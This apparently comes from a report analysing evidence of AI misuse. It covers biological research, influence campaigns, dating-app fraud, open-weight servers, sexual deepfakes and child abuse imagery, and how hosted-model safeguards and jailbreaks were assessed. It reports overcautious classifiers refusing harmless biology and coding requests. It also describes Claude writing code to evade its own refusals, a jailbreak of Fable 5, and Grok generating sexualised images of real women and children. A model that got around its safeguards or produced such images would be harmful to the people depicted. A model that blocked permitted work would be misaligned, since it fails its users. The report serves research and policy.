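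Some press reports made the cases sound more certain than Anthropic did. *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (Volz) refers to "several potential plots", but also reports that the company couldn't tell whether the research was legitimate. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) refers to "bad actors". Anthropic says that the people were working scientists and doesn't assert that they intended harm. It banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for using Claude from unsupported countries.

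Scientists acting in good faith can still contribute to a weapons programme. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme. It had thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

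These cases provide evidence about trained scientists, whom the laboratory trials mostly left out. They show that such scientists want help from leading models and will evade controls to get it, but not how much that help improved the research.

### Influence campaigns and their reach

Anthropic and OpenAI both rate influence campaigns on the six-category Breakout Scale. Category One campaigns stay within one community on one platform, and higher categories indicate wider reach. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two campaigns that had used ChatGPT. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI put the Russian campaign in Category Five and the Iranian one in Category Four. OpenAI had rated few of its earlier cases above Category Two.

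The Russian campaign ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. During protests in Bolivia in May, the campaign released a fake recording in which a water company employee said the government was about to cut off La Paz's water. The government had to deny it. The Iranian campaign invented seven journalists and offered their articles to editors. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that about a dozen outlets carried nearly 100 of these articles, and that one outlet had almost two million Facebook followers. The Iranian campaign's comments on social media attracted little attention.

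These ratings measure the reach of the campaigns, not how much AI contributed to it. The research centre's employees in Latin America, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, produced much of its published material. ChatGPT wrote fake leaked documents and scripts for recordings, some of which circulated online. But according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the people running the Russian accounts seem to have used it mostly to write reports to their superiors. NPR adds that the campaigns that placed stories in established media seem to have reached more people than those that relied on fake accounts.

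Anthropic found much the same in its nine influence cases. A French advertising agency used Claude to help fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The campaign drew hardly any response from real readers and rated only Category Two. A Russian operation in the Central African Republic reached Category Four with the help of a radio station that broadcast its material every day. AI has made text very easy to produce, but propagandists still need a way to reach an audience.

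Providers also lose track of a campaign once its material leaves their service. OpenAI investigated an operation that ran an account called Focus Lens News. It rated the public part of the operation at the low end of Category Two but said it had too little evidence to judge the effect of the covert part.

A refusal by one model doesn't necessarily end a campaign. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT declined to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. Related efforts continued with other tools, according to Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks*.

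### Fraud in which the victims don't see the AI

A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Anthropic found that over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, or roughly 90 for each person. Users had to pay to keep talking after they used up their allowance. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to make video calls and ease suspicion.

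No single conversation revealed the fraud, because the studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app. The studio also used other companies' models, one to suggest replies for the paid workers and another to make pictures, so each provider could see only part of the operation.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a similar scheme, a fake dating agency run from Cambodia that targeted young men in Indonesia. In another case, OpenAI banned a scam network that had advertised jobs in Cambodia. Some of the network's conversations with ChatGPT mentioned apparent detention and attempts to escape, so some people working in such scams may be trafficking victims themselves.

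These cases show why losses to AI-assisted fraud are hard to measure. Official loss figures are usually based on victims' complaints, and the studio had instructed its personas never to admit that they were automated. A victim who believed them would report an ordinary romance scam. Another victim might blame AI for a letter that a person wrote. To establish that a swindler used AI, investigators generally need evidence from the swindler's side, such as account records or the software itself.

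Even a correct total would overstate what AI added, because it would include money that the swindlers would have stolen without a model.

### What a scan of private servers found

The providers' records cover only hosted models. *Silent Brothers*, a study reported in January 2026, surveyed models that people run on their own or rented computers. Over 293 days, the security company SentinelLABS and Censys, a firm that scans the internet, looked for computers running Ollama, a popular program for using open-weight models. They found 175,108 such computers in 130 countries. More than a third appeared only once in the scans, while about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity.

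According to a news report carried by LexisNexis, the researchers could read the standing instructions that the servers' owners had given to roughly a quarter of the models, and they judged that 7.5% of those instructions could enable harm. That is about 1.9% of all the models observed, although the instructions they couldn't read may have been better or worse. The 7.5% figure isn't in the published study.

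SentinelLABS reports at least 201 servers, about 0.1% of the total, with standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safety limits. The count would miss a model whose owner had removed the refusals by fine-tuning, since such a model needs no special instructions. But an instruction to ignore safety limits isn't evidence of a crime.

The survey could find only servers that their owners had left open to the internet. Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on unless the owner changes a setting, so the survey would miss someone running a copy at home with the default setting. The survey is therefore much better evidence about careless owners than about secretive ones.

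It also can't show who was using the servers. Many had no password, so an outsider could use the model at the owner's expense. ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* describes a campaign in which attackers sent simple questions, such as how many states the United States has, to more than 73 AI services to find out which models they were running. If someone then used one of these servers to write fraudulent emails, investigators might trace them to an innocent owner.

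Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne, the parent company of SentinelLABS, told reporters that some of the activity was "obviously criminal" and compared the situation to an iceberg (Carrier Management, 2026). The comparison is fair in that most private use is out of sight, but the survey can't be used to estimate how much of that use is harmful.

### Chatbots sold to criminals

Criminals who don't want to set up a model themselves can buy access to one. WormGPT, a chatbot for writing malicious software and phishing emails, went on sale in 2023. Its seller said it ran on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021. Sellers later reused the name for other products. At least one of these passed its customers' requests to Grok, xAI's hosted model, and another used the open-weight model Mixtral. A chatbot sold for crime may therefore be a hosted model with special instructions.

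Buyers can't rely on a service's advertisements to know which model they are using. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. The group's software also stole customers' Anthropic credentials, which the group sold to other resellers. Anyone who counted this service as misuse of Claude based on its advertisements would have named the wrong model.

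### Why a count of cases is misleading

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) reports that the company has disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. Nobody can produce a similar figure for privately run copies of models, because nobody monitors them, so we can't conclude from OpenAI's count that hosted models are more dangerous.

Suppose criminals use hosted models for 1,000 harmful tasks and private copies for another 1,000. Providers notice 300 of the hosted cases, while police and journalists learn of ten of the private ones. The public record contains 30 hosted cases for every private one, although the true numbers are equal. If better monitoring lets providers notice 600, the ratio rises to 60 to one without any additional crime.

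To recover the true number, a researcher would have to divide the recorded cases by the share that anyone detects:

true cases = recorded cases ÷ share detected

Ten recorded cases of misuse could mean 20 in all if half come to light, or 10,000 if only one in 1,000 does. Nobody knows even roughly what share comes to light when people use private copies of a model. The share that providers detect on their own services is also uncertain, because they can't count the misuse they miss.

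The lack of records also doesn't show that private misuse is widespread, so someone who wants to restrict open-weight models can't assume that misuse is hidden wherever no cases are recorded.

Careless offenders are also easier to detect than careful ones. Three groups of Iranian propagandists hid their location from Anthropic but repeatedly told Claude where they worked and what their jobs were. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises an earlier analysis of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. Of these, 67.3% had used AI to write malicious software. This figure covers only hackers Anthropic caught, and those it missed may have worked differently.

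Providers also decide what to publish, and they have commercial interests. Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, concluded from its biological cases that trusted-user programmes were the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities, and it runs such a programme itself. The conclusion may still be right, and the company did publish some embarrassing details, including the code Claude wrote to get around its own refusals.

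The records occasionally show private use. A Chinese military researcher who used Claude to build software for attacking air defences also ran a model on an internal network and connected the software to it. Anthropic learned of this only because the researcher did part of the work with Claude. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that people behind malicious operations may use different models at different stages. If someone used a private copy of a model at every stage, neither company would have any record of it.

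A recorded case can still prove that a kind of misuse happens. The dating apps show that a hosted model can keep deceiving thousands of people at once, and the system in Mali shows that a government can use a local model for mass surveillance. Neither case shows how often such misuse happens, or whether the people involved could have done it just as well with another kind of access.

### Evidence from victims, seized machines and courts

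Evidence from outside the AI companies would depend less on who was watching. The suspected Russian spies in Anthropic's report had taken over hotel guest Wi-Fi to infect visitors' devices. Microsoft's security researchers described that method in July 2026, two months before Anthropic reported that the group used Claude. Outsiders could therefore discover the attack without access to the model's records, but Claude's role in it was much harder for them to see.

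Victims can help by keeping the original messages and files. A polished email contains almost no evidence of which model wrote it, if any did. A malicious program may contain more, because it sometimes includes the address of a hosted model or instructions meant for a local one.

Seized computers could provide much more evidence, such as downloaded weights, saved conversations and payments to a provider. The police would need to look for these on every computer seized in a given type of case, not only where they already suspected AI use. Suppose they examined 400 computers from fraud investigations and found that 120 had been used for fraud with a hosted model and 20 with a private copy. That ratio would be far better evidence than the providers' reports, because the providers' monitoring would have had less influence on which cases were counted. The sample would still include only fraudsters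 the police had caught, and some of them would have deleted or encrypted their records.

Court cases can add sworn evidence about who used a model and what for. A defendant might also explain why he chose a private copy, or whether a hosted model had refused his request first. That testimony could help show whether restricting access would have prevented the crime. But trials often take place years after the offence, so the first good court evidence about the open-weight models of 2026 may arrive long after criminals have switched to better ones.

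## Sexual deepfakes and child abuse images

Researchers can count some AI-made sexual images without waiting for a court case, because the harmful product is itself an image and people often post it publicly. Many are deepfakes, which realistically imitate a real person. Bengio and colleagues call the harm well documented, although systematic data on how common and severe it is remain scarce. Hosted services and open-weight models have both produced such images in large numbers, so researchers have a rare chance to compare the two kinds of access.

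### Models that depict a particular person

Someone with an open-weight image model can fine-tune it on photographs of one person until it reproduces that person's likeness. The resulting variant is usually a small file that others can download and use. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted 34,439 variants labelled "celebrity" on one popular model-sharing site. People downloaded them about 14.9 million times between November 2022 and December 2024.

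Not all of these variants were meant for sexual images. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of them "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude", but the site prohibited suggestive pictures of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid such tags. The researchers also labelled a smaller set by hand and found about 2,080 variants that imitated real people, 96% of them women. Some of the "celebrities" were barely known, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

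The download figures are a poor guide to the number of images, since one download can produce thousands or none. The trend in uploads is more informative. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when a better open image model came out, and by December people were adding almost 2,400 variants a month.

The site's rules applied to the sample pictures on a variant's page, so a variant could stay up as long as those pictures were decent. The site later banned such variants under pressure from payment companies. By July 2025, users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

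Hugging Face's rules forbid sexual content made without consent, and the company removed some of the tools that journalists reported to it in 2025. In June 2026 Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that one user on the site was offering more than a dozen tools explicitly intended for making nude images of people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress. Most of the uploaders Transformer had identified a year earlier still seemed to have accounts. Banning the busiest uploaders might reduce the supply, since Hawkins and colleagues found that a single user had uploaded 975 variants.

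Determined enforcement can keep material off a particular site. Hawkins and colleagues found no model variants designed to produce photorealistic images of children on the site they studied, which had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse images. But people who want such models can exchange them elsewhere.

Some people use open-weight models without downloading them, through web pages hosted by Hugging Face. AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates online platforms, tested nine image-editing tools there by asking them to undress a person in an AI-generated picture. Seven did so without any need to bypass a safeguard, according to *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026), an entry in the OECD's register of AI incidents. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) reports that 73% of the requests it monitored were sexual,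 and that 6.7% of those concerned a minor. Only 3% of the tools it audited showed any sign of checking their output. Hugging Face could switch off these pages, but the models behind them would remain available.

### Where AI-made child abuse images come from

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that works to find and remove child sexual abuse images online, identified 6,310 AI-made images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). The monthly rate was therefore about 2.8 times as high. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and sex.

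The longer trend is less regular. In 2025 the IWF found 8,029 AI-made images and videos, 14% more than in 2024, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443. If the IWF counted both years the same way, the number of still images fell by about a third, from about 7,000 in 2024. The 2026 figures show stills rising again.

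These counts cover what analysts found and assessed, and one person can produce many images. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that AI accounted for about 1% of the abuse images the organisation recorded in 2025. That small share doesn't reduce the harm to a particular child. Offenders have trained model variants on photographs of known victims, and other people can download those variants for free. One of these victims is a woman now in her twenties who was abused between the ages of three and eight.

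IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) calls open-source systems "the tool of choice" for offenders who generate this material, because they run offline and nobody moderates them. In some dark-web forums, offenders warn each other against hosted services such as xAI's chatbot Grok, since a provider could trace them. Some forums ban members who try to use hosted services this way. In December 2025, analysts found 202 variants of open-source systems on one forum, many made to imitate particular children.

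Saxe's expectation that offenders avoid monitored services therefore fits these forums better than it fits the hackers in Anthropic's records. This is probably partly because the hackers gained a lot from using a leading model, whereas open image models are already good enough for what these offenders want. But the IWF's evidence about which models made the images comes mainly from what offenders write, and the IWF hasn't published the share made with each kind of model. It also can't see much of the material, which is on private devices and encrypted networks.

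Offenders outside such forums may be less careful. According to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*, the IWF found that people had used Grok's own app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13. Many offenders are children themselves. In a 2023 case in Spain, 20 girls came forward as victims of "nudify" apps, which turn photos of clothed people into fake nudes. Investigators identified 11 boys as having made or shared the images. In South Korea, teenagers made up more than 80% of those arrested after a wave of sexual deepfakes in 2024.

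British children can report sexual images of themselves to the IWF through its Report Remove service. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) records 420 reports in the first half of 2026 in which the child believed some of the images were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. The child may be mistaken, and not every image meets the legal definition of abuse material. But because these reports come from victims, they can reveal images that circulate only within a school, unlike a search of forums.

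### Grok in the winter of 2025–26

Anyone can publicly address the chatbot Grok through its account on the social network X. On 29 December 2025, X added a feature for altering photos. Users then asked Grok to undress women and children in real photos, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually, and Grok posted the results. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) estimated that in nine days Grok made at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, about 41% of its posts.

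The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, arrived at a higher total by counting images of men and children as well and covering 11 days. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) explains that the group drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok produced in that time. With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 of the sample as sexualised, including 101 that probably showed children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. It then scaled these numbers up:

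12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 3.0 million sexualised images

101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 23,000 sexualised images of children

In a random sample of this size, chance would typically move the first estimate by no more than about 1% either way. The second estimate depends on only 101 images, so its range is wider, roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The definitions create more doubt than sampling does, because an analyst has to decide whether a picture of someone in swimwear is sexualised and whether the person looks under 18. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) used another definition on about 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January and found people in minimal attire in 53% of them. The estimates from the three analyses therefore range from about two fifths to two thirds of Grok's images. An AFP report carried by LexisNexis points out that CCDH didn't say how many of its images lacked the consent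 of the person pictured. The total number of victims is unknown, but it was clearly very large.

X restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical limits on undressing people on 14 January, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Neither step worked completely. The Star reported that people without a subscription could still edit images and undress people. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* says the separate Grok app reportedly still allowed this after the second restriction. The estimates of the number of images end at about the time of the first restriction, so they can't show how much the restrictions reduced it.

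Governments reacted within days. Indonesia and Malaysia announced they would block Grok, according to Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* (2026), which quotes The Guardian. The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, called the situation "disgusting" and "shameful" before X imposed the second set of limits. The British government also pressed X to comply fully with UK law, according to Gilmour's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research* (2026). Conger and colleagues report that authorities had opened investigations.

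Requests to undress someone are easier to judge than the swindler's request for a deadline reminder. X could see which account had posted the photo and which account was asking Grok to undress the person in it. It could also have refused all such requests.

### A burst from one service, a steady supply from the other

Grok let everyone on a large social network make sexualised images without skill, equipment or a separate website. CCDH estimated that it produced more than 270,000 a day. Open variants reach fewer people at once, because most users have to find a file and get it running. But nobody can withdraw a variant that people have already downloaded, whereas X could change Grok for everyone within days.

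The total harm depends on both the rate and how long it lasts. Suppose people with downloaded variants make 10,000 sexual images of real people a day. They would need 300 days to match what Grok produced in 11, but they could carry on after that for as long as they liked. (The 10,000 is invented, because nobody knows the real figure.)

The published counts don't show which kind of access does more of this harm. Researchers could count the images Grok posted publicly, but they can't count those people make with models on their own computers or in hosted apps that keep results private.

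X's restrictions also came too late for people if others had already seen or saved fake nudes of them. To protect them, limits had to be in place before the launch. xAI had the opportunity to add them then and didn't use it well, just as OpenAI had the means to contain its agents and failed to.

The two kinds of access also seem to attract different offenders. Limits on popular services and easy apps should do much more to stop the schoolboy or colleague who acts on impulse than to stop the forum members who already avoid hosted services.

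### Laws against the images and the tools

The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, whether real or AI-made. IAPP's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* explains that this part took effect at once, so it already applied during the Grok episode, but platforms had a year to prepare for their duties. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to give people a way to request removal, and to take down the image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these duties (FTC, 2026).

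A removal law helps only after someone has posted an image online and the victim has found out about it. It doesn't cover an image that stays on its maker's computer, and an altered copy may need a new request because it is no longer identical to the original.

The first enforcement came in May 2026, when the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudify tools, threatening penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The FTC objected that the companies appeared to have no process for victims to request removal. A nudify company could presumably answer that complaint by adding such a process and still sell fake nudes.

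Some laws go further and ban the tools themselves. InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026), a Ukrainian news item based on The Guardian's reporting, says that British law now forbids adapting or distributing models for making child abuse images, and that developing one can bring up to five years in prison. By June 2026, Britain had also passed a ban on distributing tools for making sexual images of adults without consent, but it was not yet in force, according to Transformer. In the first half of 2026, the United States had no explicit federal ban on either kind of tool, according to Transformer and the IWF. The IWF also reports that a US district court found that the constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-made abuse images, though not their production.

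The European Parliament approved a ban on nudification systems on 16 June 2026. AI Forensics explains that it covers systems designed to make intimate images without consent, as well as those that lack reasonable safeguards against it. The second category matters more for a general service like Grok, which wasn't designed as a nudify app. The ban applies to users as well as companies. It was due to start on 2 December 2026, subject to formal adoption by the EU's member governments. Even if it started on schedule, it is only days old and has no enforcement record.

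EU law on child abuse images is less settled. The IWF's 2025 review found that AI-made abuse images were not illegal in some member states. A proposed directive would criminalise these images across the EU, along with AI models made to generate them. It was still under negotiation in March 2026, and in October the IWF (2026) again urged the EU to act.

The police have a longer record of enforcement than the regulators do. A deputy director of Britain's National Crime Agency said in March 2026 that police were arresting nearly 1,000 people a month over online child sexual abuse, though the figure doesn't show how many cases involved AI. South Korea responded to its 2024 crisis by making it a crime to possess or view sexual deepfakes, and by raising the sentence for making or sharing them to seven years. To enforce such laws, the police have to find the images. A victim or classmate will often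 report an image sent round a school. But if someone makes an image with a downloaded model variant and never shares it, the police may not find it unless they seize the computer for some other reason.

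## How well safeguards on hosted models work

Each request to a hosted model passes through the provider's systems, so the provider can block it, check who sent it, or review it weeks later. None of these safeguards is reliable alone, so providers combine several, an approach they call defence in depth.

### Four layers of protection

The innermost layer is refusal training. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers have people rate a model's answers and then train the model on the ratings. Developers also devise attacks and train the model to resist them.

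Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports tests of Mythos 5 with refusal training as its only safeguard. Anthropic sent the model single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. About 97% of the answers gave no help with the harm, and roughly 3% gave some. The model refused only 0.03% of sensitive but legitimate requests, so refusal training rarely blocks honest users.

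The next layer is classifiers, which Fable 5 runs in two stages for cybersecurity. A probe, a small detector that examines the numbers inside the model as it works, screens all traffic. It sends anything suspicious to a separate language model, and their combined results determine whether the conversation is blocked. If the probe flagged 3% of 10 million daily requests, the second model would have to read only 300,000.

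When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's apps, an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the app notifies the user. Programmers using the API get a refusal with a reason unless they set up a fallback. Fable 5's new classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and work on building rival advanced models. The classifiers made no measurable difference in the test across 16 policy areas, presumably because they don't cover most of those areas.

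Account checks apply to the customer instead of the request. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in some countries, for example, and it verifies security professionals who want to use Opus 4.8 for work that its safeguards would otherwise block. Checks on ordinary accounts are easier to evade, as the hackers with stolen API keys showed.

In the last layer, analysts review past traffic for patterns that no single request would reveal and ban the accounts responsible. With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic began keeping all business customers' traffic for 30 days. It promised not to train models on this data and to log every time a person looked at it. A hospital that sent patients' notes to Fable 5 would have to accept this retention, which gives it another reason to prefer an open-weight model. Bans also have limits, since the life scientists' platform returned soon after it was banned.

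Several layers of safeguards protect much better than one only if they fail on different requests. Suppose refusal training stops 97% of 1,000 harmful requests, which leaves 30. A classifier that misses 1% of those at random would let through 0.3 on average. But a request disguised well enough to get past the model's refusal training may also get past the classifier. If half of the 30 do, 15 get through, which is 50 times as many. Safety engineers look for such common mode failures.

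### The cost of catching almost everything

A provider can usually make a classifier miss fewer harmful requests only by letting it block more harmless ones. Suppose people send a provider 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest:

harmful requests missed = 1,000 × 0.01 = 10

harmless requests blocked = 9,999,000 × 0.005 ≈ 50,000

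The classifier also blocks 990 harmful requests, so fewer than 2% of the requests it blocks are harmful. Harmful requests are so rare that almost any realistic classifier would block mostly harmless ones. A provider that banned everyone whose request it blocked would mostly ban honest customers.

Reviewing whole accounts rather than single requests helps distinguish attackers from harmless customers. If false alarms were random, a customer who sent 20 harmless requests in a day would have about a one in 7,500 chance of being blocked three or more times, while an attacker might be blocked 20 times. But false alarms aren't random, because someone who tests networks for a living may trigger a cybersecurity classifier all day. A reviewer therefore needs to know what the customer does.

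The provider can also make the classifier stricter. Suppose a new setting catches 99.9% of harmful requests but flags 3% of harmless ones. It misses one harmful request instead of ten, but blocks about 300,000 harmless ones instead of 50,000. For each additional harmful request it catches, it blocks nearly 28,000 more harmless ones. That would be absurd for preventing fraudulent emails but might be sensible for preventing the model from giving instructions for making a weapon.

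Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5's classifier deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. It calls this a "safety margin". Someone who gets slightly past the classifier may reach only material inside the margin, which wouldn't help an attacker much.

The margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier Claude model. At launch, Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, though the share was presumably far higher for people working in security or biology. These false alarms were less disruptive because the fallback to Opus 4.8 gave most customers a weaker answer instead of none.

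### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. On the same day it offered Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of vetted organisations. Anthropic published interim results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had tested Fable 5's safeguards. Within a few hours, the testers got the model to answer single questions about hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but they couldn't reliably get it to complete a long task.

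Researchers at Amazon then found a way past the safeguards, and the US government learned of their report. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models.

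The letter ordered Anthropic to stop exporting both models and to deny them to all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including its own employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that no government had previously caused a developer to stop offering a model to the public.

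The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that the order relied on rules about military intelligence in specific countries, and that using them to require a licence for every foreign person was "without precedent". A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. In July the official in charge of export controls, Jeffrey Kessler, told a congressional committee that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one, according to S&P Global (2026).

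The government blamed Anthropic's response to the warning. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a senior official saying so, and a source who said the company had dismissed the first concerns. It also reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the government had then acted "reluctantly".

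Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on 12 June, the company said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. It said it had seen a demonstration in which Fable 5 found a few minor, known software flaws. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked the company to take down the model within 90 minutes. The source denied that the company had refused to fix anything.

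On 30 June, Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every other model the company tested on the same task could do it too, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 and Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

This comparison is good evidence that the results in Amazon's report gave attackers very little, but it doesn't show what else the technique might have unlocked. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos 5, which contradicts the claim that it unlocked all of them. Outsiders would need to see Amazon's report and try the technique on harder tasks to judge who was right.

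On 26 June the government let a list of approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again, though Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, in more than 99% of cases, blocked the technique Amazon had found. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The company also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Fox Business reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that it wasn't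 clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

The 99% figure applies to one technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block the next one. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained the model now refused basic biology questions too. If Anthropic's account is right, the fix made the model less useful to honest users in order to close a gap that had barely helped attackers.

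Anthropic could cut off all Fable 5 users on the day of the order, but it knew too little about its customers to cut off only those the government was worried about.

### What the classifiers should block

After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a list of the cybersecurity requests that its classifiers should and shouldn't block. It has four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
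|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malicious software, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a network to test it, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block it until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
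| Benign use | Fixing known flaws, analysing logs, studying malicious software | Allow it, apart from false alarms |

The categories depend on how much an ability helps attackers compared with defenders. Defenders regularly use some techniques on the prohibited list, such as evading antivirus software, but Anthropic blocks them because they can do so much harm and are common in real attacks.

Anthropic described the behaviour in Amazon's report as a borderline case involving only routine defensive work. Most of it does seem low-risk. But Anthropic's own list classes writing exploits as high-risk, so the code that showed how to exploit a flaw seems to fall outside the safety margin, even if weaker models could write it too.

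The list also shows how narrow a classifier's scope can be. These classifiers exclude fraud and scams that don't involve malicious software or another cyber element, although separate ones cover some of the excluded topics. The stranger's fake bank email could therefore pass a cybersecurity classifier that was working as intended. By contrast, the Hugging Face staff who couldn't get hosted models to analyse their attack log were doing work that Anthropic classes as benign.

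Whether a request in the high-risk category is legitimate depends on who is asking and whether they have permission, so Anthropic relies on vetting. Organisations in its defensive programme, Project Glasswing, get Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards. At launch, Anthropic also announced a programme that would give selected biologists the model without the biology safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones.

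Removing only the safeguards that block a customer's work is a sensible precaution. Someone who stole a biologist's login still couldn't easily use it to attack a bank. But they could ask the biology questions that Fable 5 blocks for other users, and Anthropic would have to detect the theft from the account's behaviour.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

The dispute in June was partly about how serious the jailbreak was, and there was no agreed way to measure that. Anthropic has since published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0, for findings that need no urgent response, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

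Assessors give a jailbreak points on four measures and add them up. Capability gain is how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools. Breadth is the number of different harmful tasks it works on. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn of it. If the capability gain is zero, assessors rate the jailbreak CJS-0 and stop there. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which they can raise but not lower.

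Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had let a model find the flaw before anyone else could. The same jailbreak would score CJS-0 today because every security scanner can detect Log4Shell.

That makes sense for a flaw that defenders can find and fix, but the moving baseline is a problem here too, because a jailbreak's score will fall as weaker models get better at hacking. The scale is therefore more useful for deciding which jailbreak to fix first than for tracking total danger.

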